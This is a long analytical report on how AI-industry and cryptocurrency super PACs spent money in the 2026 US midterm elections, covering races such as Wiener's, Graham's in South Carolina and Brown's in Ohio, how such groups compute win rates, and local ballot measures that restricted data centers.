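Some AI workers donated directly to Wiener's campaign. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that by the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 to all federal recipients, and OpenAI employees 162 worth more than $300,000. It named Wiener and Bores among the candidates Anthropic employees favored. Many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety. A dollar given directly is worth more to a candidate than a dollar given to a super PAC, because the candidate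 decides how to spend it and can buy television time near an election at lower rates.

Wiener also had help from Families for an Affordable SF, a super PAC that had spent more than $260,000 supporting him by the end of March. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess* reported that the group shared some paid staff with his campaign and openly planned door-to-door work with it. The joint planning was allowed because the FEC decided in 2024 that the ban on coordination between super PACs and campaigns does not cover canvassing.

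By election day, nearly all of Leading the Future's reported spending had gone to supporting candidates and opposing Bores, which left too little for a serious campaign against Wiener. The network had good reasons to stay out of the race. Chakrabarti and Chan both wanted tighter control of AI, so defeating Wiener would not have produced a member of Congress friendlier to it. By the time Wiener faced Chan alone, the network also seemed unlikely to repeat its campaign against Bores.

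### What authorship brought the candidates

Writing a frontier AI law seems to have attracted supportive spending for both Wiener and Bores. Public First spent far more supporting each of them than the nearly $800,000 it averaged in the other races where it reported spending. According to Newsroom America, Wiener attributed this support to being ahead of every other American lawmaker in proposing and passing AI rules. That overstates his record, since Colorado and Utah had passed AI laws in 2024. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) more accurately credits him with the first major state AI safety law. Public First also backed candidates with little public record on AI, so writing a law was not a requirement for its support.

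Bores faced attack spending over his AI law, but Wiener did not. Leading the Future targeted Bores while Governor Hochul was still deciding whether to sign his bill, the RAISE Act. A campaign against him might have influenced her, or at least shown other governors what to expect. Governor Newsom had already signed Wiener's SB 53, so attacking Wiener could no longer affect that bill. Bores was also an easier target because he was a little-known Assembly member and Democrats disliked his past work at Palantir.

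After Bores lost, Axios argued that his defeat did not mean future candidates would retreat from AI safety. Wiener did not retreat, but he had built much of his reputation on the issue and could hardly have abandoned it. His victory may reassure other legislators that they can write an AI law and still win a seat in Congress, but it doesn't show that a candidate can survive an $8 million attack, because he never faced one.

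Of the candidates Public First had supported in 11 races, only Bores had lost by the end of June, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Leading the Future attacked Bores but not Wiener. Their results don't establish that the attack made the difference, because two candidates with even chances would produce one win and one loss half the time. The races also differed in ways unrelated to AI. Bores faced the retiring member's choice and a $10 million super PAC in a crowded primary, while Wiener was the better-known candidate in a two-person general election. Lasher's victory makes the comparison harder because a supporter of the RAISE Act was going to win New York's 12th District whether or not the attack on Bores worked.

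## South Carolina's Senate race and the networks' November record

Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, by more than four points. The race was an exception for the network, which by autumn was spending most of its money on candidates who were almost certain to win. Public First also spent heavily on some candidates who lost in November, most of them Republicans.

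### How Graham became the nominee

Lindsey Graham represented South Carolina in the Senate for more than two decades and became one of Trump's most prominent Senate allies. After his death, his sister Darline Graham took over the seat in July 2026. Silverman and Frank (2026) wrote in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* that Trump "personally appointed" her, but South Carolina's governor fills vacant Senate seats, so Trump's role can only have been informal. Trump also backed her for the Republican nomination, which she won after a runoff.

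The seat looked safe for Republicans, since Trump had carried the state by 17.9 points in 2024 and Lindsey Graham had won his last election, in 2020, by 10.3. But Graham's sister had only about four months in office before the general election and almost no voting record.

Graham's main statement on AI policy was "We need to build data centers," which she said in an August debate. According to Rouhandeh, many other Republicans were backing away from the subject by then. Rouhandeh thought the industry supported Graham because it was desperate to keep its allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI. One friendly senator was probably also worth more to Leading the Future than one friendly House member, because an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

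The $4.8 million came from American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, and Building the Future, its committee for supporters of data centers, as Sataua reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Other totals for the race range from nearly $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because the counts ended on different days or left out one of the committees. By any of these counts, Graham received far more than anyone else the network supported. Rouhandeh put Graham's total at more than three times that of any other candidate backed by pro-AI groups.

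### "Data Center Darline"

Andrews, a doctor, often called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" at campaign events and set up a website at DataCenterDarline.com. Government That Works PAC, which supported Democrats in Senate races, used the nickname in an advertisement that showed portraits of respected South Carolina leaders and asked whether Graham was ready to join them. The narrator said data centers were "bankrolling her campaign" so they would face no regulations.

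The advertisement's claim was only loosely accurate, because Leading the Future's main donors were not data center companies and its super PACs gave no money to Graham's campaign itself. But it was roughly right about what her supporters wanted, since one of the two committees backing her existed to help politicians who wanted more data centers. Rouhandeh described Government That Works, which criticized others' funding, as a dark-money group itself.

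The nickname combined Graham's own position with the source of her outside support. Because of her debate remark, she could not simply say that she had no control over who ran advertisements for her. The remark itself would have been a fairly ordinary argument for economic development without the outside money. Nida Allam had attacked Valerie Foushee over AI money in much the same way in North Carolina's March primary, but lost.

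Data centers were only one of Andrews's themes. In a statement to Newsweek, she said voters wanted a senator who would lower their costs, end the war, stand up to data centers and special interests, and fix the health care system. She also said Washington insiders had "handpicked" Graham, and Trump's support for him made that easy to believe.

A New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 had the candidates tied at 48 percent. Trump held rallies in the state on October 21 and October 29, which suggests that Republicans also thought the seat was in danger. Leading the Future added more money in the last days of the race.

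The Associated Press called the race for Andrews on election night, according to *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race* (Broderick, 2026). She led 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent in the next day's count. CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) called her win a stunning upset, and The Sumter Item's *Democrat Annie Andrews wins US Senate election in South Carolina* (2026) said it had broken decades of Republican dominance. Democrats had last won a Senate election in the state in 1998.

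South Carolina moved about 22 points toward the Democrats compared with the 2024 presidential result. The national House vote moved about 16 or 17 points over the same period, and a shift of that size would have left Graham barely ahead. Andrews did about five points better than the national shift alone would have produced. The nickname may have contributed, but so may Graham's inexperience and the loss of her brother's personal following.

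### The shift toward safe seats

In July, Leading the Future had more than $30 million in reserve. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead. But the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, according to WIRED figures that Stan cites.

Public First also held back. By late October, the two networks had spent roughly $59 million on the primaries and the general election. Sledge traced 5 percent of their direct spending to contested general election races, which comes to about $3 million, and Graham's race probably accounted for most of it.

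Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". By his account, the companies' support had become a liability for candidates. South Carolina's race at least partly fits that explanation, because Andrews made Graham's supporters an issue. Stan also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

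The networks say they support both parties, which gave them another reason to stay out of close general elections. A primary in a safe seat is a contest within one party, and the other party has little reason to care who wins. A close general election can decide who controls Congress, so a group that helps a Republican win one angers Democrats across the country. That was a serious risk in a year when polls favored the Democrats. Leading the Future took that risk in South Carolina, where the winner had campaigned against the network's money.

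#### What money in a safe seat can achieve

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls spending on near-certain winners a "back the winners" strategy. Cryptocurrency groups have used it to reward loyal politicians and to improve their own success rates.

Several races on White's results page fit this description, although its figures combine AI and cryptocurrency money. These super PACs spent $512,385 supporting Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, in a district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. They spent $150,000 supporting Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, in a solidly Republican district. They spent nothing on either man's opponent.

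Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from the Bronx, had $2.8 million of support, all but $5,000 of it during the primary. The primary money could have affected who held the seat, but the $5,000 could not have. Counting Torres only as a general election win would hide this difference.

Spending on a safe seat may still help a group, because the winner will vote on AI bills, perhaps for many years, and may remember who helped. But a member who was going to win anyway has much less reason to be grateful than one who would have lost without the group's support.

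### Both sides in competitive races

White's classification is one way to judge the networks by the same standard. Forecasters rate races, from least to most certain, as Toss-up, Lean, Likely or Solid. White treats Toss-up and Lean races as competitive. In Likely and Solid races, she asks whether the money helped the favorite or the underdog.

By that standard, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, as White reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals are a poor measure of how AI money fared, because more than $64 million of the losing money was cryptocurrency spending in Ohio. White also treats Public First and Leading the Future as one industry, although each would welcome some of the other's defeats.

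The table shows each side's spending separately in six races from White's list of competitive contests, including Montana's 1st District, which was still undecided when she published the list. The amounts include money spent in the primaries.

| Race | Money for lighter regulation | Money for stronger regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None of note | Graham lost |
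| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None of note | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,067 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | None of note | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | None of note | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
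| Alabama 2nd | None of note | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |

Leading the Future spent about $5.9 million in these races and lost all three that it entered. The groups that wanted stronger regulation spent about $3.4 million, and roughly $2.5 million of that, a little over 70 percent, was on the winning side. Their record is much better, but it covers only four races and leaves out Ohio, where groups skeptical of AI had spent heavily against the losing Republican, Jon Husted.

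Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. Trump had endorsed Flint, according to Fox News, and Flint conceded when he was almost six points behind. In North Carolina, Buckhout ran against a sitting Democrat, Don Davis. An advertisement there attacked her for her support from an AI super PAC, according to *The AI Election* (2026), a study by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies. Opponents in South Carolina also used the network's support against the candidate it backed.

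Leading the Future can reasonably reply that it spent its money on Buckhout in the primary, which she won. Public First can say the same of Alabama, where it spent all of its $960,000 helping Marques win a primary. The Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, kept that seat even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favor.

#### Other AI money in Senate races

White's list also includes four Senate races in which Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks, supported Republicans who lost. It spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa and $81,000 on Roger Marshall in Kansas.

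The group does not fit clearly on either side of the table. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology "for their benefit". In it, the group objected to regulation by the left but did not say what rules it would accept. Adding its four defeats to Leading the Future's record would make the industry's results look worse than the evidence supports.

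### Public First's wins and losses

Bloomberg reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed (59 percent) had won. At the end of June, the network had lost only one of its 11 races, Alex Bores's, so at least six more of its candidates must have lost after that.

The network's clearest success in a competitive race was in Colorado. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, shares the credit because it helped Rutinel win the primary.

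In Nebraska, Public First spent a quarter of a million dollars supporting Ricketts, but only in his primary. In the general election he beat the independent Dan Osborn by 50.3 percent to 43.7, after the cryptocurrency network Fairshake spent $13.5 million attacking Osborn. Public First's spending, months earlier, can have had very little effect on that result.

Some of Public First's other winners, like Leading the Future's, were in safe seats. Valerie Foushee and Scott Wiener both count toward the 10 wins, although neither was at real risk of losing to a Republican.

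Its most expensive loss in November was probably that of Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican on whom it had spent $1.49 million. White wrote that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs were undefeated in the races they were always going to win. De La Cruz is an exception if those races include seats like his, which forecasters rated "Likely Republican" in March.

#### The two networks in Florida

As of June, the two networks had directly opposed each other only in the Bores primary. They did so again in Florida's 25th District, a race that attracted much less attention. Public First's Republican committee spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, and Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, spent $259,574 supporting the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, 51.5 percent to 46.4 percent.

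Leading the Future was on the winning side of both direct contests, even though its opponents outspent it each time. In Florida it had backed a sitting Democrat in a Democratic year, so the win is only modest evidence of its influence. Sataua included the race among the most competitive, but White did not list it, so it is not in the table. If it were, Leading the Future would have won one of its four races, and the groups favoring regulation would have lost two of their five.

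The race also shows that a Democratic victory was not always a victory for AI regulation, since the pro-regulation network had backed the Republican and the industry's network had backed the Democrat. Stan concluded from Sataua's race-by-race results that most Republicans backed by either side had lost. Among the Republicans named here whom Public First backed, Ricketts won, and De La Cruz, Marques and Singer lost.

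#### Tomorrow Together

Tomorrow Together, which won all six of its races, had two advantages over the larger networks. It supported only one party, and it chose its candidates after polls had begun to show Republicans in trouble even in conservative states. Public First had committed most of its money months earlier, and because it planned to build support for AI rules in both parties, it had to back Republicans in a year when many Republicans lost.

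### How the networks described the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" in a statement quoted by Stan. That fairly describes Leading the Future's results in the closest races, but the industry's candidates won in safe seats and will help write any federal AI law. The new members include Chris Gober of Texas, one of the first candidates the network backed.

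In the spring, Leading the Future's Zac Moffatt told Fox News that success in the primaries had allowed the network to "expand our footprint". After the Bores race, his colleague Josh Vlasto told Axios that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. A supporter in a safe seat is as useful for that aim as one in a close race, since each has one vote in Congress.

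The aim also explains why a network could lose most of its close races and still present the election as a success. White complained that the two industries' statements did not show how badly their money had done in races where it could make a difference. Her main example was Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races in the table, but it backed candidates in so many safe seats that it may well have won a larger share of its races than Public First, which won 59 percent.

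## Ohio's Senate race and the cryptocurrency industry's losses

The technology industry's most expensive defeat of 2026 came in Ohio, where cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, from returning to the Senate. Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. The sum was the most the industry had ever spent on a single race, White reported, and nearly five times what it spent on any other in 2026.

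Some of the same people were behind the cryptocurrency and AI campaigns. Andreessen Horowitz or its founders helped finance both Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, and Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto worked for both. Soon after the 2024 election, Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase added $48 million to Fairshake's fund for 2026, according to CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site. The overlap is partial, since the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen supported Alex Bores.

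Brown's defeat in 2024 was the best-known success of the method that Leading the Future copied. AI became an issue in the 2026 race because Brown made data centers one of his main themes.

### Brown's defeat and return

Brown represented Ohio from 2007 to 2025 in the Senate, where he chaired the Banking Committee, which handles much of the law on cryptocurrency. In 2023 he said the industry had "betrayed the public interest". Janssen (2026) writes in *Why Sherrod Brown Might Beat the Crypto Industry This Time* that Brown's record on the committee was perhaps the most important reason Fairshake targeted him.

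The network spent about $40 million against Brown in 2024, and he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno by 50.2 percent to 46.4, according to Bricker Graydon's *2024 General Election Results and Analysis*. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

Fairshake claimed more than the result justified. Trump won Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, so Brown did more than seven points better than his party's presidential candidate. The advertisements may have lost him the last few points, but he would have had a hard race without them.

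Brown's second campaign was for the final two years of the term that JD Vance had won before becoming vice president. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, had appointed Husted to the seat in January 2025. In May 2026, Fairshake still had $165 million and had not announced its targets for the autumn, which infuriated Republicans who had supported the industry's bills, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Fairshake confirmed in September that it would spend $30 million against Brown.

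The industry ended up spending about twice that. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that it spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown. Some of the money came from other groups, including the Digital Freedom Fund, a super PAC backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss.

CNN projected Brown as the winner on election night, when he led by 48.5 percent to 46.6 with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. David Cohen of the University of Akron told Janssen that comparing Brown's 2024 and 2026 campaigns was "like comparing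 apples and oranges". Brown shared the 2024 ballot with Kamala Harris, who did badly in Ohio, while in 2026 he ran against an unpopular president and a little-known opponent.

The $64 million may have helped Husted even though Brown won. Brown's election-night lead implies that Ohio moved about 13 points toward the Democrats from the 2024 presidential result. The national House vote moved 16 or 17 points over the same period, so Husted did a few points better than the national shift alone would have produced. In South Carolina, Graham did about five points worse than that shift would have produced. However, Ohio had been moving toward the Republicans for years and might have shifted less than the country even without the advertising.

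### "The face of data centers"

In July, Brown released an ad calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". He accused Husted of having "cut sweetheart tax deals" and rushed approvals while residents' electricity bills rose sharply, according to Signal Ohio, a nonprofit news organization. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that Brown spent millions of dollars on this message over the summer.

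Husted had a long record that Brown could use against him. Sivaraman reports in *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* that Husted, as lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025, played a central part in bringing several billion-dollar projects to the state and backed tens of millions of dollars in tax breaks for them. Brookings, a research institute, noted that he had called data centers a tremendous economic opportunity for Ohioans. Like Graham in South Carolina, he could not easily disown his public position.

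In advertisements quoted by MPR News (2026), Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks, far more than the tens of millions that Sivaraman reported. The larger figure may cover the state's whole system of tax breaks, for which the governor and the legislature were also responsible.

The candidates' positions in 2026 were closer than the advertisements suggested. Both said technology companies should pay for the power their data centers use, and neither wanted a moratorium, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026). In July, Husted introduced a bill that would make state regulators consider charging the largest users of electricity for the costs they create. The candidates disagreed mainly about who was responsible for the projects already under way and whether Ohio should keep paying to attract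 more. A state sales-tax break for new data centers had been on hold since May, and DeWine said in August that he would leave it on hold for his successor, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026).

The argument focused on the largest of those projects, a site in Pike County, in southern Ohio, planned by OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, the developer SB Energy and the US Department of Energy. It would use 8 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of eight large power plants. The project could also bring 35,000 jobs by 2032, and construction unions, one of Ohio's largest labor groups, wanted the work. Brown's attacks put him at odds with them, which was awkward for a politician with strong union support.

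Republicans thought the attack was working. In a leaked memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which helps elect Republican senators, described the race as "a dead heat" and called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station. The memo is unusually direct evidence because a party rarely has a reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weakness, though the committee may have had one here. It privately warned AI companies that a Husted defeat could reduce support for data centers across the country, which might have led them to spend more to save him.

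After the election, *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) cited Brown's victory as one sign of public anger at the AI industry. At the least, campaigning against data centers did not stop a Democrat from winning a state that Trump had carried easily.

### The industry's other losses and wins

Fairshake lost two more competitive races in November, both for House seats held by Republicans. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, so he was one of the industry's most useful allies. Cryptocurrency groups spent $1.9 million supporting him and opposing Mitchell Berman, the Democrat who beat him. Bill Huizenga lost his seat in western Michigan.

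Other cryptocurrency groups did badly in Senate races. The Digital Freedom Fund spent $700,000 in Iowa, where the Democrat Josh Turek beat Ashley Hinson. In Michigan, a super PAC linked to Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming spent $810,000 supporting Mike Rogers, who lost to Abdul El-Sayed. In Texas, the industry spent $1.4 million supporting Ken Paxton, who lost to James Talarico. These sums were too small to matter much in statewide races, and Fairshake's record does not include them.

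The industry's largest defeat before November was in Illinois, where Fairshake and its allies spent $10.3 million attacking Juliana Stratton in the March Democratic primary for the Senate. Stratton won the primary by nearly eight points and the seat in November. White also counted $2.5 million spent against La Shawn Ford in a Chicago House district and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida, both Democrats who won their primaries and then their seats.

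The industry did better in primaries overall. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that, or 64 percent, supported the winning side. In Kentucky they spent nearly $8 million on Andy Barr, who won the Republican nomination and then the Senate seat Mitch McConnell was giving up. They also helped the Republican Barry Moore in Alabama's Senate primary and the Democrats Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia.

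Fairshake's one victory in a competitive general election was in Nebraska. It spent almost $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn, who was unexpectedly close to unseating the Republican senator, Pete Ricketts. Osborn had spoken positively about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake was protecting Ricketts, a proven ally who sits on the Banking Committee, rather than punishing an opponent of the industry.

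### How to calculate a win rate

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered. White sorted the races by how certain the result had been beforehand and also counted the money. These methods give very different success rates for the same races.

| What to count | Fairshake's record | Success rate |
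|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's own count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Dollars spent | About half of $154.5 million | About 50% |

White's two main groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, compared with Fairshake's 86 in 93. Both counts give a win rate between 91 and 93 percent.

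The first figure is so high because the network's candidates were expected to win four-fifths of the races. Such races are also cheap to enter. White found 26 seats in which cryptocurrency super PACs had each spent about $150,000. A network that had won 10 of 18 competitive races (56 percent) could spend $150,000 on each of 26 certain winners and raise its record to 36 of 44 (82 percent). This would cost $3.9 million, about 6 percent of what the industry spent in Ohio.

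Measuring results by dollars spent gives a $150,000 victory far less weight than a defeat that cost tens of millions. Six defeats account for nearly all of the half of Fairshake's money that was spent on losing efforts. The campaigns for Husted, Huizenga and Steil cost $58.6 million, and the failed attacks on Stratton, Ford and Gilbert cost $14.9 million, for a total of $73.5 million. The $58.6 million must cover Fairshake's network alone, since the whole industry spent more than that in Ohio.

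The dollar figure is also weak because a single race dominates it. Fairshake probably spent more than $50 million in Ohio. If about one voter in a hundred there had switched from Brown to Husted, roughly 85 percent of the network's money would have gone to winners instead of 50 percent. Its win rate in competitive races would have risen only from 56 percent to 61 percent, and its overall win rate only from 92 percent to 94 percent. Money also goes to the hardest races, so a network that takes risks will look worse by this measure than one that avoids them.

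The 18 competitive races are the best guide to whether Fairshake can change who wins, although they are few and nobody knows how its candidates would have done without its help. Its overall win rate is nearly useless for that purpose. Fairshake claimed a rate of 91 percent in 2024, when Brown lost, and 92 percent in 2026, when he won after the industry had spent 60 percent more trying to defeat him than it had in 2024.

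### Fairshake's defense

Fairshake describes its purpose as supporting allies. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said it was "an issue-focused organization" that backed candidates in both parties (Lang, 2026, *Analysis-Crypto donors navigate mid-term spending dilemma after Senate bill defeat*). On this view, it makes sense to spend money on a candidate who is sure to win, because the winner may sit on a committee that writes the industry's bills and is more likely to take a call from a group that helped. A network that wants friends in Congress can reasonably judge its success by the share of its candidates who took office, which was 92 percent.

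Some of the industry's executives preferred this approach to attacking opponents. They told Lang that the industry could hurt itself by attacking Mark Warner of Virginia and Cory Booker of New Jersey, two Democratic senators in fairly safe races who sat on the committees that drafted its most important bill. One executive said that attacking Democrats "didn't do us a lot of good". In the House, the industry spent about $1 million each on the Democrats Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, who had voted for its main bills and were likely to win anyway.

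The industry's recent bills provide some evidence of how much access helps it in Congress. In 2025 Congress passed its law on tokens tied to the dollar with support from both parties. But the Clarity Act, a much broader bill on how the government regulates cryptocurrency markets, failed in the Senate in September 2026. White (2026) reported in *Issue 110* that the bill needed 60 votes to advance and that no Democrat voted for it. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, a longtime supporter of the industry, urged other Democrats to back the bill the day before the vote, then voted no. Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego did not vote for it either, although cryptocurrency groups had spent about $10 million on each of them in 2024.

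Trump's financial disclosure, which showed $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency profits, had made the bill much harder for Democrats to support. The industry's allies in Congress stopped helping it when doing so became politically riskier. Leading the Future's allies might do the same.

Fairshake's claim to support both parties was also weaker in 2026 than in 2024. By Grigera Naón's count, it spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. The rest of its $154.5 million went to opposing Osborn, an independent. In general elections, the industry spent no more than about $1 million to help any Democrat. Newer groups were more openly partisan. According to White, the Winklevoss twins gave $5 million to Fairshake in 2024, but for 2026 they put more than $21 million into the Digital Freedom Fund, which promises to advance Trump's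 plans for cryptocurrency.

The cryptocurrency industry favored Republicans in an election that gave Democrats control of every committee in both chambers from January. Democrats plan to investigate cryptocurrency companies with ties to Trump. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, called Brown's return to the Senate a major setback for the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026). The industry spent more than $100 million over two elections to keep him out of the Senate, and he could now chair the Banking Committee again.

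## Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 41 local contests decided whether to limit data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI and most other internet services. They chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them, across nine states, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia. Ohio held 21 of the contests, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, Wisconsin and North Dakota held one each. Overall, 77 percent of voters opposed development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

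Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. MultiState, a government relations firm, links the spread of such measures to Maine, where Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium. Six other local votes had already taken place in 2026, and the side that wanted limits won all six. Three more were due in December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

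### What the measures did

| What voters decided | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, mostly on large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
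| Refusal of rezoning, a new land use or negotiating terms | 6 | Wilmington (4) and Ashville, Ohio; Boulder City, Nevada |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Nine of the 40 results have no legal force, and several others still allow developers to build. Janesville's measure, for example, requires a public vote only for projects over $450 million on one former factory site. Mahoney therefore overstated the results in writing that voters had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones.

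Nine Ohio communities based their measures on a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit data centers using more than 25 megawatts. That would allow small server buildings but not the sites companies now build for AI. The project planned for Pike County would use 320 times the limit. Supporters of the amendment needed 413,487 signatures by July to reach the 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and are now aiming for 2027.

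#### Perry and Monterey Park

More than 87 percent of voters in Perry, a village in northeastern Ohio, approved a measure that sets conditions on local tax breaks for the largest data centers but does not ban the centers themselves. To get the tax breaks, developers must first accept noise limits and take out a bond that the village can claim against if the promised local tax revenue does not arrive. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* compares the bond arrangement to an insurance policy.

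Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, took the strictest approach in one of the earlier votes, in June. Its Measure NDC changed the city's general plan, which governs land use, to prohibit data centers throughout the city. Only another public vote can lift the ban. The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88.34 percent, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The arguments put to voters concerned air quality, drinking water, health, and electricity and water rates. Residents had spent months fighting a project on Saturn Avenue. In November, Edgewater, Florida, also voted for a permanent ban.

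Perry's conditions on data centers and Monterey Park's ban won almost the same share of the vote. Neither place voted on the other's option, so the results don't show whether most opponents want no data centers or would accept one on better terms.

#### Projects already under way

Voters in Trenton, Ohio, passed a data center ban by 80 percent to 20. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reported that the ban blocks a plan for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project and casts doubt on the future of a site that the developer Prologis is already building. But the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus under construction nearby, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. New land-use rules often can't stop a project that already has its permits.

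Rogelberg also reported that Ashville's voters had chosen to block a campus already under construction. According to Bonatesta, voters only overturned a resolution setting terms for the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX, and the vote may delay the project without ending it.

### The exception in North Dakota

The one exception was Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, where voters rejected an amendment to the town's charter by 325 votes to 105. The amendment would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings based on "substantial" evidence before the town approved any large industrial project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have banned or limited data centers, although headlines described the result as a vote for them.

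Harwood's council had already rezoned 320 acres in September 2025 so that the Texas company Applied Digital could build a data center, and the amendment would not have affected that project. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the new requirements would also have applied to other businesses and cost too much for such a small town. Residents who disliked the data center could therefore vote no without helping the project, and might have thought the amendment came too late to be worth the expense.

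*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the amendment's supporters blame the campaign against it. Their leader, Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, said residents had only about three weeks' notice before construction began. Hankey and the mayor of Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital two months earlier, according to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026).

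Both explanations may be right. With only 430 votes cast, a mayor's opposition and an organized campaign could easily have had a large effect. In most of the other contests, voters decided whether to allow data centers, while in Harwood they decided how much paperwork and public discussion to require.

### The complaints and the industry's answers

Jamil Davis, who organizes for the group Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers were the main things people mentioned when canvassers knocked on their doors. Mahoney wrote that data centers had contributed to steep price increases nationwide. Where the grid lacks spare capacity, a utility may build power plants and lines for a data center and spread some of the cost over all its customers, which can raise their bills. But a data center also helps pay for the existing grid, so bills can fall where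 there is capacity to spare.

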